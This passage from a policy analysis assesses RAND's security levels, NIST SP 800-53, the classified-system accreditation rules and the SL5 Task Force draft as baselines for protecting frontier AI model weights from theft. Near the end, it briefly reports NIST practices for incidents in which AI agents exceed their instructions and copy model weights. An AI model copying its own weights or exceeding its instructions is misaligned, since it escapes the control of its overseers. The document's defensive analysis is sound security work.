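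RAND also calls for independent layers of protection, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. They differed over details at SL3, and at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what was possible. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

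### A goal and a list

RAND calls its lists benchmarks that represent "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It expects to correct them over time, and wants them to inform security teams' decisions without overriding them. On the highest level, it wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and it expected developers to need help from the national security community. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the report's first author, Nevo, writes that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states. He proposes that the American government help build data centres that could do both, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

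"SL3" can mean either a security goal or RAND's benchmark for reaching it, and whether RAND's work could serve as good practice depends on which one a regulator means. The goal is a system that would probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The benchmark is a list of measures that RAND estimates such a system needs as a minimum. A developer could implement the whole list and still miss the goal, perhaps because attackers had found a method unknown in 2024, or could achieve the goal with different measures.

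The list fits HSE's scheme much better than the goal does. A goal such as stopping a criminal syndicate resembles the general duties in the 1974 Act. To show it had met the goal, a developer would have to estimate its own chance of stopping an attack, and good practice exists largely to avoid arguments over such estimates. An inspector would also have little to check until the weights were stolen. With the list, the inspector could check whether more than 20 people were able to copy the weights. Similarly, the employer's goal with the metal press is to keep the operator's hands uninjured, but the inspector checks for a guard.

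ONR's outcome-based principles for nuclear security are a weak counterexample, because ONR approves each site's plan itself and takes much of the detail from other documents. A regulator of model weights could similarly set a RAND security level for each model and recognise RAND's list as the normal way to reach it. RAND names IEC 62443, the series of standards on industrial control systems, as an example of the more prescriptive approach that its benchmarks resemble.

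The goal would still matter once a regulator had recognised the list. A developer that wanted to replace a listed measure would have to show that the substitute was at least as effective against the attackers named in the level, which is a more definite test than effectiveness in general. The regulator could also use the goal to tell when the list is out of date. RAND scored attacks as they stood in 2024 and warned that some could become easier. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) told a conference in May 2025 that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, which many servers run. AI companies have released much more capable models since then. If criminals with such tools can do what previously took an intelligence service, SL3 will need more measures to meet the same goal.

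RAND has continued to avoid setting requirements. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the levels to the techniques and know-how that developers use to build models. They consulted 20 experts, identified 44 attack vectors and defined five parallel levels, each of which builds on the measures for weights. They call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It is meant to show which measures a developer would probably need if it wanted, or was expected, to protect a given technique from a given attacker. Developers use their own cost-benefit analysis to decide which techniques are worth protecting.

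That puts the developer's own analysis where HSE would put a recognised standard. But a regulator could still use RAND's lists differently than RAND intended, and the phrase about what others expect of a developer leaves room for a regulator to set the expectation. The regulator would then need to know whether the lists were good enough to use as a baseline.

### Applying the recognition conditions

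The benchmarks fail condition 1, recognition by a regulator. Neither RAND nor a developer that cites its levels in a pledge has the power to declare that the measures satisfy a legal duty. Use of the levels in an official text, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, carries more weight, but an authority would still have to accept particular measures as sufficient. This would be the easiest failure to fix, because an authority could recognise the benchmarks without rewriting them, as ONR has done with standards written for government.

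**Risk, cost and feasibility.** It is less clear that RAND's lists meet condition 2. RAND considers the risk to society as well as to the developer, and gives public security as a reason to protect weights. It also asked its experts which measures they would most advocate after considering the costs, including lost productivity. But it does not publish an estimate of the cost or benefit of each measure. A regulator that adopted the lists therefore could not yet say that RAND had weighed the cost of each measure on developers' behalf.

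The omission matters little at SL2, where the measures are conventional and the experts agreed on them. At SL4 and SL5, the measures most damaging to productivity were also the most controversial, and estimates of their costs and benefits varied widely. Even SL3 includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, although RAND reports that many experts consider them ineffective. Some of SL4 may not have been feasible when RAND published it. SL4 calls for developers to audit the source code in all their hardware, but RAND described network cards and the processors that run AI models as a particularly large gap. RAND also judged that the technology for keeping weights encrypted during use was not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

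The benchmarks do well on condition 3, which puts engineering before procedure. SL3 requires developers to enforce their rules through software where they can, for instance by disabling links in emails from outside instead of relying on staff not to click them. It also removes part of the hazard by cutting the number of copies of the weights. SL4 moves the critical protections into hardware. Vetting and training still matter from SL3 upwards, but mainly for threats from people whose work requires access.

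**Scope.** RAND's report is probably clearer on condition 4 than a general security standard would be. It covers the theft of weights from frontier language models and similar systems, and considers training, research, internal use, public access over the internet and copies run by other organisations. It excludes sabotage, misuse of a model through its normal interface, and models the developer has already released to the public. It also states its assumptions. For example, RAND accepts that limits on outgoing data might no longer work if much smaller models became dangerous.

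However, RAND does not say which models need which level. A developer with a new model could see what SL3 involves but not whether the model needed SL3 or SL4. The condition requires a standard to define when it is relevant, so a regulator would have to supply a rule linking a model's capabilities to a level.

**Clear specification.** Many of the measures are precise enough for an inspector to check. Under SL2, for instance, developers must install security updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 days on the systems that serve users. Under SL3, the limits for critical updates are 2 and 7 days. Other measures, such as SL4's "significant investment in advanced security systems", would be hard to enforce.

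Some of RAND's figures are also inconsistent. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests keeping the total data that leaves the environment each year below 1 per cent of the size of the weights. It also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60 per cent of the size of a one-terabyte model. On staffing, SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, while SL4 requires about 100 people. A company with 5,000 employees would already need 250 at SL3, so the SL4 figure would add nothing. These faults are minor in a document that offers examples to security teams, but a regulator would have to correct them before using the figures in a legal baseline, because a developer could otherwise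 choose whichever figure suited it.

### Which level developers meet

Established practice can satisfy condition 5, so it would help to know which level developers already meet. But developers keep most of the details secret, and there is little public evidence.

The most specific estimate comes from a 2025 talk by Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that has since drafted a standard for the highest level. She estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. She presented this as her own judgement and noted that companies do not publish their levels. The estimate is now more than a year old, and it is unclear whether being "at" SL3 means that a developer has completed RAND's list or that it could actually stop a criminal syndicate.

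More recent evidence is less direct. Brass-Gershovich and her co-authors write that the measures at their lower levels match industry best practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". These measures are for protecting techniques, but they build on the corresponding measures for weights. The paper does not report inspecting any developer. Their statement and Thiergart's estimate together suggest that SL2 is probably common among frontier developers, but neither source shows that SL3 is.

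It is difficult to call SL3 or SL4 established practice on this evidence. They could still qualify as good practice, because a standard can also meet condition 5 by being clearly specified in writing. HSE's treatment of higher standards also shows that it does not limit good practice to what most companies already do. If regulators could recognise only common practice, developers could keep the baseline low by all neglecting the same measure.

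This reply is limited because condition 2 still requires the measures to be technically feasible. A regulator could point to a single developer that had made an SL3 measure work and ask the others why they had not. The regulator could not do that for SL5 as a whole if Nevo is right that no existing facility reaches SL5.

SL2 would therefore be the easiest level to recognise now, but a baseline that leaves out insiders and organised criminals seems too weak for the most capable models. SL3 is a better target, provided that a regulator corrects the figures, reviews the costs and removes measures that experts think are ineffective. Under HSE's approach to high hazards, a developer that met SL3 would still have to consider the more practical parts of SL4, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, and could reject one only by showing that it was impracticable or that its cost was grossly disproportionate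 to its benefit.

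## Testing NIST SP 800-53 as a baseline

RAND wrote its lists for model weights, but no regulator has recognised them. US federal agencies, by contrast, must choose controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to protect their computer systems. But NIST wrote the catalogue for systems of every kind, so a developer using it to protect weights has to work out which controls apply.

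### From catalogue to control list

NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, groups its controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and physical and environmental protection (PE). AC-3, for example, covers enforcing the rules on who may do what in a system. Many controls have enhancements, numbered in brackets, that make them stricter. AC-3(2) adds dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve certain actions.

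Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. SI-2 requires an organisation to install security updates within a certain time of their release, but the organisation chooses the time. RAND's lists, by contrast, specify the time limits. Under NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a value becomes a permanent part of the control once the organisation chooses it. An assessor therefore tests the organisation against the value it chose.

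The same document, numbered SP 800-53B, contains the three NIST baselines: low, moderate and high. To pick one, an organisation rates the harm it would suffer or cause if its system lost confidentiality, integrity (protection from unauthorised changes) or availability. The worst of the three ratings decides the list:

NIST baseline = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A system that holds frontier weights would almost certainly rate as high, because theft of the weights is a loss of confidentiality that could harm a whole country. That rating is based on the harm a failure could cause, while RAND defines its levels by the attacker's skill, so the high NIST baseline may not match SL3, SL4 or any other RAND level.

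Since one high rating is enough to require the high list, the list also covers dangers that have little to do with theft. NIST names nearly 40 controls and enhancements that support only availability, such as backup sites and emergency power, and ten that support only confidentiality. A developer whose service could safely stop for a day might be allowed to use weaker versions of the availability controls, but not of the controls that keep the weights secret.

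NIST expects organisations to adjust their list of controls, a process it calls tailoring. An organisation can drop controls that do not apply, such as rules for wireless networks in a building that has none. It can also substitute other controls, set the values that some controls leave blank, and add controls from the rest of the catalogue. It must record its reasons for each removal, and its own responsible officials must approve them.

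NIST's rule on substitutes resembles HSE's but is looser. NIST says a substitute should give "equivalent or comparable protection", whereas HSE wants proof that an alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. NIST also allows substitution because the original control is not cost-effective or would interfere with the organisation's business. More generally, it lets organisations consider cost, schedule and performance when they choose controls. A developer that tailors the baseline itself can therefore consider cost before setting its minimum, which reverses HSE's order.

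### What "we comply with 800-53" leaves open

Two developers can both truthfully say that they comply with NIST SP 800-53 and still have very different security practices. For example, one might adopt the low baseline, give itself 90 days to install security updates and ask its own staff to assess the result, while the other adopts the high baseline, allows two days for updates and hires outside assessors.

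A regulator would have to ask each developer for its tailored control list, the values it used to fill in the blanks and the name of the assessor. The choice of baseline also affects the assessment. Of NIST's low, moderate and high baselines, only the moderate and high ones include independent assessors, and only the high one includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. None includes red team exercises, which imitate a real adversary more fully.

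Official schemes can narrow these choices. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal briefing, notes that contractors must implement SP 800-53 under federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the American government's approval programme for cloud services. "FedRAMP High" is a more informative claim than "we comply with 800-53" because it refers to a particular control list and an outside assessment. But that list is separate from the high NIST baseline, so a regulator would have to check whether it includes the controls that matter most to weights. The approval also applies to a particular cloud service, so a developer could hold it for the service it sells to government while training its next model on machines that nobody has assessed.

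### Looking for theft controls in the high list

Three controls in the catalogue are directly relevant to weight theft: dual authorisation, prevention of exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data) and protection against emanations (stray signals from equipment that a nearby spy might be able to decode). The table shows which NIST baselines include these and some related controls.

| Control | Use against a weight thief | NIST baselines that include it |
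|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Stops one person from copying the weights alone | None |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Stops the weights from leaving the network | None |
| PE-19, information leakage | Limits what a spy can learn from emanations | None |
| SI-4(18), analyse traffic and covert exfiltration | Helps to find a slow or disguised transfer | None |
| SC-26, decoys | Attracts intruders to a fake target | None |
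| AC-2(12), account monitoring for atypical usage | Draws attention to an engineer who starts copying large files | High |
| SC-7(21), isolation of system components | Separates the machines that hold weights from the others | High |
| SC-7(5), deny by default | Blocks any connection that nobody has approved | Moderate and high |
| SC-28(1), cryptographic protection | Makes a stolen disk useless without the key | Moderate and high |

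NIST includes none of the three main controls in any baseline. A developer that adopted the high baseline unchanged would still have useful defences, since it would have to block unapproved connections, encrypt stored weights and monitor for unusual behaviour. But an administrator authorised to decrypt the weights could get past all of these. Encryption would not stop them, and monitoring may raise an alarm only after a copy has left the developer's systems, when the developer can no longer get it back.

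A rough calculation shows how much dual authorisation might add. Suppose that 20 people can each copy the weights, and that each has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If a theft needs two willing people, the chance falls to

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹

which is about 1.7 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller because colleagues are not independent of one another. A thief might recruit a friend or trick a busy colleague into approving a request. Even so, it is hard to see why a developer with 20 such people should be free to leave the control out.

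The omissions follow from the assumptions behind the lists. NIST says its baselines do not address the presence of insider threats or advanced persistent threats. The latter are skilled, well-funded attackers, often working for states, who stay inside a network for a long time. An organisation that faces either threat will probably need additional controls. All three baselines do include training on insider threats, but this relies on honest staff noticing something and reporting it.

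RAND's threat model includes insiders at SL3 and intelligence agencies from SL4 up. NIST's high baseline is therefore a reasonable start for a frontier developer, but treating it as complete would go against NIST's instructions.

### Where AI clusters break the usual assumptions

Besides lacking some necessary controls, the high list includes some that are hard to apply to the computers that train frontier models. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examines this problem. It surveys widely used standards, including SP 800-53, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists, and asks where their assumptions would fail in a data centre with a single owner, dedicated to training frontier models.

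Its main finding is that the standards "were not designed to secure the AI training context", though it considers many of their controls still applicable. The most important gaps concern four parts of an AI cluster.

- **Internal traffic.** Conventional security concentrates on data entering and leaving a data centre. In a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange huge volumes of data with one another, and their network lacks the points at which a conventional system would inspect traffic or enforce rules. Dividing the network into segments is also less useful.
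- **The management plane.** Administrators control the cluster through a separate set of tools and networks. These include baseboard management controllers, small processors that can restart a server or change its low-level software even if its operating system is off. An intruder who takes over this layer may be able to spread across the whole cluster.
- **Checkpoints.** During training, developers regularly save the state of the model so that they can resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A 90-day training run that saves one every six hours produces 360 copies unless someone deletes the old ones.
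- **Detection and response.** Monitoring tools that work in an office may not cope with the volume of data in a cluster. A one-terabyte file crosses a 400-gigabit link in 20 seconds, which leaves little time to react.

Stopping the cluster to investigate is expensive too. If a developer has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a day's pause costs $4.8m. A security team might well hesitate to order a pause in response to an ambiguous alert, so a regulator would do better to decide in advance who may stop a training run and on what evidence.

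The Foundation for American Innovation also notes that there are few suppliers, so buyers have little power to demand more secure hardware, and that emanations controls are scarce outside classified facilities. Its analysis does not cover the data centres that serve models to customers, and the Foundation expects the problem to become more complicated when other analyses include them. Those data centres also hold copies of the weights, so there are probably more gaps than these four.

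Without a standard for AI, developers either treat a cluster as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls. The foundation recommends starting from the high NIST baseline and recording where the chips' networks and the management network need different controls. In the meantime, it advises developers to restrict access to checkpoints as tightly as to their most privileged systems, isolate the management network, and plan specifically for how to respond to weight theft. This is sensible advice for a security team, but it would give a regulator a common baseline only if someone combined the developers' records into a single list.

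ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, which appear in many companies' security claims, are no better as baselines. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is a type of auditor's report on a service company's controls. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed both, and its main finding applies to them as much as to SP 800-53. A certificate or report also covers only the systems within its stated scope. Before giving either any weight, a regulator would need to know whether the scope included the training cluster and which controls protected the checkpoints.

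### NIST's unfinished work on AI

NIST could fill many of these gaps with an overlay, a document that adjusts its controls for one kind of system. According to NIST, an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set values that the controls leave open. NIST could therefore use one overlay to make choices for all frontier developers that ordinary tailoring leaves to each developer.

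The closest existing example is SP 800-234, an overlay for high-performance computing (the supercomputers scientists use for large simulations). NIST wrote it with other agencies, national laboratories, companies and universities. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, plan to build on it because supercomputers and AI clusters have much the same structure, with zones for computing, storage, access and management.

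For security purposes, supercomputers and AI data centres differ most in the access zone. A supercomputer mainly serves researchers who log in to run their own work. An AI data centre may also answer requests from the public and exchange data with outside systems, which gives attackers more ways to reach it.

NIST published the first public draft of SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, in July 2026. The draft names model theft, insiders and attacks through baseboard management controllers among the threats, and treats AI agents as possible insiders because they act on their own. Its recommendations are general, and include keeping better logs, requiring human approval for critical actions and using hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing. It mentions that some high-security data centres could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, but suggests no figure.

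The draft is too optimistic about "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every user and request afresh instead of trusting those already inside. Guo and Tomlinson write that it prevents an attacker from stealing a model even if one component is compromised. Zero trust would make theft harder, but an insider with valid permission to read the weights could pass every check.

The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the people who operate the data centre, all of which NIST intends to cover in related work. Many of RAND's measures for SL3 and SL4, such as background checks and supplier reviews, fall into the excluded areas. The draft describes threats from insiders and suppliers, but a regulator would need another document to specify most of the remedies.

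Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres have "a lack of established standards, guidelines, and best practices". The conclusion comes from a standards body, which is well placed to judge, and a developer could cite it to argue that no good practice exists yet. But ordinary controls on passwords, updates and access would still apply to the developer's computers, as they do to anyone else's.

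Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a revised version since. On 16 October NIST and two other agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or evaluation. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include strict lists of permitted network connections and single out the copying of model weights. The practices address copying by AI agents, but tight control of outgoing connections would also hinder a human thief.

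NIST's other project would deal with AI systems more directly. It was first called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). In October 2026 NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". NIST plans five overlays, four for organisations that use or adapt AI and one for developers. The project page lists model weights among the components the overlays will address.

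Progress on the overlay has been slow. In June 2025 a NIST researcher, Martin Stanley, promised one within six months to a year, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands* (2025) reported. NIST later aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026 the NIST page still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026, which is for predictive AI rather than for developers.

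The overlays will be voluntary when they appear, and NIST says an organisation may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as it likes. NIST also designs the overlays to work alongside an organisation's existing controls, so a developer whose existing controls are weak may be less secure after applying an overlay than the title implies.

### How far SP 800-53 meets the recognition conditions

SP 800-53 comes closer than RAND's benchmarks to meeting condition 1, recognition by a regulator. Selecting a minimum set of its controls is mandatory for federal systems, and NIST counts a system that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf as federal. But a developer's private research cluster is not a federal system, so using the catalogue there is voluntary. Even where AI statutes point to NIST, an authority would still have to specify which controls, with which values, were enough to protect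 weights. NIST could not settle this for a private developer, because it writes standards but does not enforce them.

SP 800-53 is strong on condition 5, clear specification, once someone has filled in the blanks. Each control has a number and fixed text, so a developer, an assessor and a regulator can all refer to the same requirement. A control such as SI-2 sets no particular standard until its blanks are filled in.

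NIST meets condition 4, a clear scope, and is more open about its assumptions than many bodies that write general standards. It assumes general-purpose systems on a network, and lists the circumstances that its baselines do not address. These include insiders, advanced persistent threats and classified information. Classified information is on the list because American classified systems have their own instruction, CNSSI 1253. The high baseline alone is therefore not relevant good practice for weights that a state might want to steal.

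NIST SP 800-53 partly meets condition 2. NIST considers harm to other organisations and the nation as well as to the system's owner, and it submits proposed changes to the lists for public review. It does not publish a cost and benefit for each control because it expects organisations to consider cost during tailoring. The controls are feasible in ordinary computing, where organisations have used many of them for years. Some of the network controls may not be feasible in a training cluster, because it lacks inspection points.

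Condition 3 requires engineering before procedure, but the catalogue includes both without requiring that order. NIST suggests that a small organisation could replace separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task between people, with more auditing, training or staff screening. To satisfy condition 3, a regulator would have to forbid such substitutions wherever the stronger control was practicable.

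### Who should do the tailoring

Defenders of SP 800-53 can reply that the high list is meant to be tailored, so the standard should not be judged by the unaltered version. They are largely right about the content. Every control that the table above shows as missing from the high list is already in the catalogue, so a regulator could add it without drafting anything new. The SL5 Task Force has written its draft standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, which suggests that the format can handle very demanding measures.

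Tailoring cannot add an inspection point to a network that has nowhere to place one. Chip and network suppliers would have to change their products to make that possible. Until they do, the regulator would have to rely on controls elsewhere, such as a limit on the data that can leave the cluster as a whole.

Who does the tailoring is a more serious question. If each developer does its own, it chooses which controls to add, fills in the blanks, weighs the costs and has its own officials approve the result. This is more orderly than an open-ended cost-benefit analysis, and it would leave records that an inspector could read. But the developer still sets its own minimum, which HSE's definition of good practice does not allow.

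A regulator could avoid this by publishing one overlay for all frontier developers. The overlay would start from the high NIST baseline, add dual authorisation and exfiltration prevention, and set the values that NIST leaves to each organisation, perhaps using RAND's figures for SL3. Developers could add controls, but to replace one in the overlay they would have to convince the regulator, rather than their own management, that the substitute was at least as effective.

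## Testing the rules for accrediting classified systems

A classified American computer system cannot operate until a named official has accepted the risk of running it. SP 800-53 has no such step for a private developer, whose own managers approve whatever tailoring they choose. The rules for classified systems are also designed for a threat much like the one facing frontier developers, because foreign intelligence services have spent decades trying to steal state secrets. Their weakness as a baseline is that they rely on government officials and powers, so a company following them has to find substitutes.

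### Permission to run a classified system

Agencies approve computer systems through the Risk Management Framework, a NIST process with seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. For national security systems, the categorise and select steps follow *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), usually known as CNSSI 1253. The instruction overrides NIST's documents where they differ.

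To categorise a system, the owners of its information, who may work for a different organisation from the one that runs it, rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. NIST then uses only the highest of the three ratings, whereas CNSS keeps all three, which gives 27 possible categories. A cluster used only for research on frontier weights might rate high for confidentiality and integrity but low for availability. Under NIST's rule, its developer would start with the full list of controls for a high rating, including backup sites. CNSS's rule would keep the strict controls on confidentiality and integrity but set lighter ones on availability, so the developer could spend more of its budget on preventing theft.

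CNSS builds its baselines by adding controls to NIST's and setting some of the values that NIST leaves blank. It assumes that the organisations concerned face insider threats, and that skilled state attackers are targeting their systems and may already have access to them. NIST's baselines do not address either threat. CNSS warns that its own baselines provide only minimal protection against these threats, and a system that holds classified information needs a further overlay.

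An organisation may tailor these lists too, but it may not remove a control for lack of resources to implement it. Instead, it must record the gap and the resulting risk in its plan for corrective action. HSE similarly refuses to consider whether a duty holder can afford a measure. CNSS does let organisations consider whether a control would add needless complexity or maintenance costs, but they must base any removal on a risk assessment.

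The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for authorising their systems in *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* (ICD 503). The authorising official must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer. A security assessor, who must be a different person, first tests the controls. The official then authorises the system, authorises it with conditions or refuses, and must explain the decision. By authorising a system, the official explicitly accepts a defined level of remaining risk.

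ODNI brings cost in at this point by asking the official to consider budgets and schedules alongside security and the agency's mission. An official can therefore authorise a system that lacks some of its listed controls if the mission seems to justify it. HSE is stricter about its minimum, at least for new plant, but ODNI partly compensates by telling agencies to accept only as much risk as the mission requires and by barring officials from delegating the decision when a breach would have a high impact.

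The process has many critics. *Outpaced* (Carroll 2026) reports that it has been described as ineffective, slow and duplicative. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that the Defense Department has replaced the Risk Management Framework with a faster, more automated approach. A chart in the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* assigns the old steps to five new phases, which suggests that much of the framework has survived under another name. A regulator that copied the process for AI developers, who change their systems constantly, would probably meet the same complaints.

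### Rooms, people and cloud services

Authorising a computer system does not establish that the room around it is secure. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), or ICD 705, sets uniform physical and technical requirements for SCIFs, the rooms and buildings where agencies keep sensitive compartmented information, a specially restricted class of intelligence. Under Defense Department criteria on EverySpec, an online library of standards, Secret and Top Secret information does not necessarily need a SCIF. An AI standard that required SCIF construction would therefore require more than the government does for some of its own secrets.

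An accrediting official approves the facility, which typically takes a series of approvals, according to slides from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024). If the project needs protection against emanations (TEMPEST), a government specialist reviews the designs and gives final direction. Under ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, every intelligence agency must accept a facility that another has accredited without waivers. But Spangler and Adler's *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* reports significant shortfalls in how agencies apply this rule to contractors' facilities.

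Staff need clearances. A RAND report explains that applicants must need classified information for official duties and have a government agency as sponsor. An AI developer therefore can't apply to have its engineers cleared to handle its own weights unless the government classifies the weights or gives those engineers classified work. A separate ODNI policy (2008) governs who is eligible for access to SCI.

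| Step | What it checks | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | The harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do | Authorising official or a representative |
| Control selection | Whether the tailored list suits the system's risks | Authorising official or a representative |
| Authorisation | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Authorising official, after a separate assessor's tests |
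| Facility accreditation | Construction, alarms, entry and emanations | Accrediting official, with a government TEMPEST specialist if needed |
| Clearance | Whether a person is eligible for classified information | Government agency |

Cloud companies that hold Secret data for the Defense Department must meet Impact Level 6 (IL6). The *SL5 Control Catalog* describes IL6 as a combination of FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, the overlay for classified information and a set of additions called FedRAMP+. If two of these conflict, the one later in that list prevails. IL6 is the government standard closest to an AI developer's situation because it applies to private companies running large data centres, although the secrets they hold belong to the government.

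### The SL5 Task Force's draft

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to adapt these rules for private developers. They wrote version 0.1, published in March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, which wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029.

The draft is a partial overlay on SP 800-53. For each control it covers, it reproduces NIST's text, adds guidance for AI and sometimes fills in values that NIST leaves blank. It includes the three controls missing from every NIST baseline (dual authorisation, exfiltration prevention and emanations protection). But it covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so a developer could follow version 0.1 in full and still lack many ordinary controls. The authors intend to build the complete overlay on IL6.

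Under the draft, all work on the most sensitive models takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connections. Only isolated groups of machines within that network, called weight enclaves, have direct access to the weights. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. They can experiment more freely on the rest of the network. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights out would take too long to be useful even if nobody noticed the attempt.

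All of this equipment must sit in "Red Zones" built to an applicable part of ICD 705. A Red Zone is a continuous enclosure with two interlocking doors at every entrance, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where protected material is accessible, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. The shorter limit would presumably apply to running servers. Racks in weight enclaves need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues are sometimes stricter than the government. For example, they require armoured or alarmed cabling for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, whereas a SCIF needs it only for unencrypted traffic.

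An air-gapped network cannot give the public access to a model. The authors justify this restriction with their main use case, a developer close to fully automating AI research, which would earn more from using its model internally than from selling access. A developer that sells access to the same model over the internet would need a different arrangement, so the draft covers only part of what frontier developers do today.

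The enclaves also make it difficult to train one model across several sites. Each enclave must stay within a single facility, and networks may not link enclaves directly. Any transfer above the outbound limit must travel on encrypted drives. The draft does not set that limit, but under RAND's suggestion for SL4 (5 per cent of the size of the weights each year), an update as large as the model would take 20 years to leave the enclave. Two sites that would normally exchange updates every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day, could exchange them only once a day by daily courier. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily courier exchanges as a speculative option for some kinds of training, but they acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible and list the problem among their main open questions.

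### When the developer signs for itself

The draft replaces the government's accrediting official with the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager, and it replaces security clearances with private vetting. These two changes matter more than any single control.

The first still produces a formal decision by a named person, which is better than a vague corporate promise because someone has to answer for it. Its defenders could add that government agencies also approve their own systems. The authorising official is usually the agency's chief information officer, who wants the system to work and has to stay within a budget.

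An agency is still more constrained than a company would be. CNSS and ODNI write the rules it must follow, and the accrediting official is a public servant. Other intelligence agencies share the risk because their systems are connected, and they can take a dispute to the intelligence community's chief information officer. When a private contractor builds a secure facility for government secrets, a government official accredits it.

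An AI developer is more like the contractor, but it also owns the information. Under the draft, the developer would decide which models need protection, choose the controls and then accredit its own site. Its chief security officer might have to tell the chief executive that a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars cannot start. Some security officers would do that, but a regulator could not rely on it.

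Thiergart and colleagues recognise the problem in an appendix, where they call the arrangement "self-certification" and ask whether it "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation". Self-certification is the more accurate name. The arrangement may improve a developer's internal discipline, but it gives outsiders little more evidence than the developer's statement that it meets the standard.

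ICD 503 suggests a better division of work. ODNI tells agencies to use security assessments by outside bodies, including contractors and non-governmental organisations, as much as possible if they used consistent standards, but the person who accepts the risk must be a government employee. Private specialists could similarly inspect a developer's enclaves while a public official decided whether the site could hold the weights. This would preserve the main value of accreditation without requiring the government to employ hundreds of AI security testers. The arrangement would require a law, because a public official has no general power to stop a company from using its own data centre.

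### Vetting without government powers

Under the draft's private vetting, the developer divides staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custody of the weights. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for security clearance applicants, and the developer checks it against sources that a private company may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the developer also interviews the person and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

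Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and there must always be two of them. An engineer from a chip supplier would need an escort throughout a repair. Large data centres need frequent repairs, so the rule would require many SenL-5 staff, and trusting that many people is itself a risk.

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but also say private vetting is "inherently limited". The first of their main open questions is whether it is sufficient for SL5. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from government or new legal powers. They are also unsure how to apply an equivalent standard of screening to staff who are not American citizens, or how far privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they propose.

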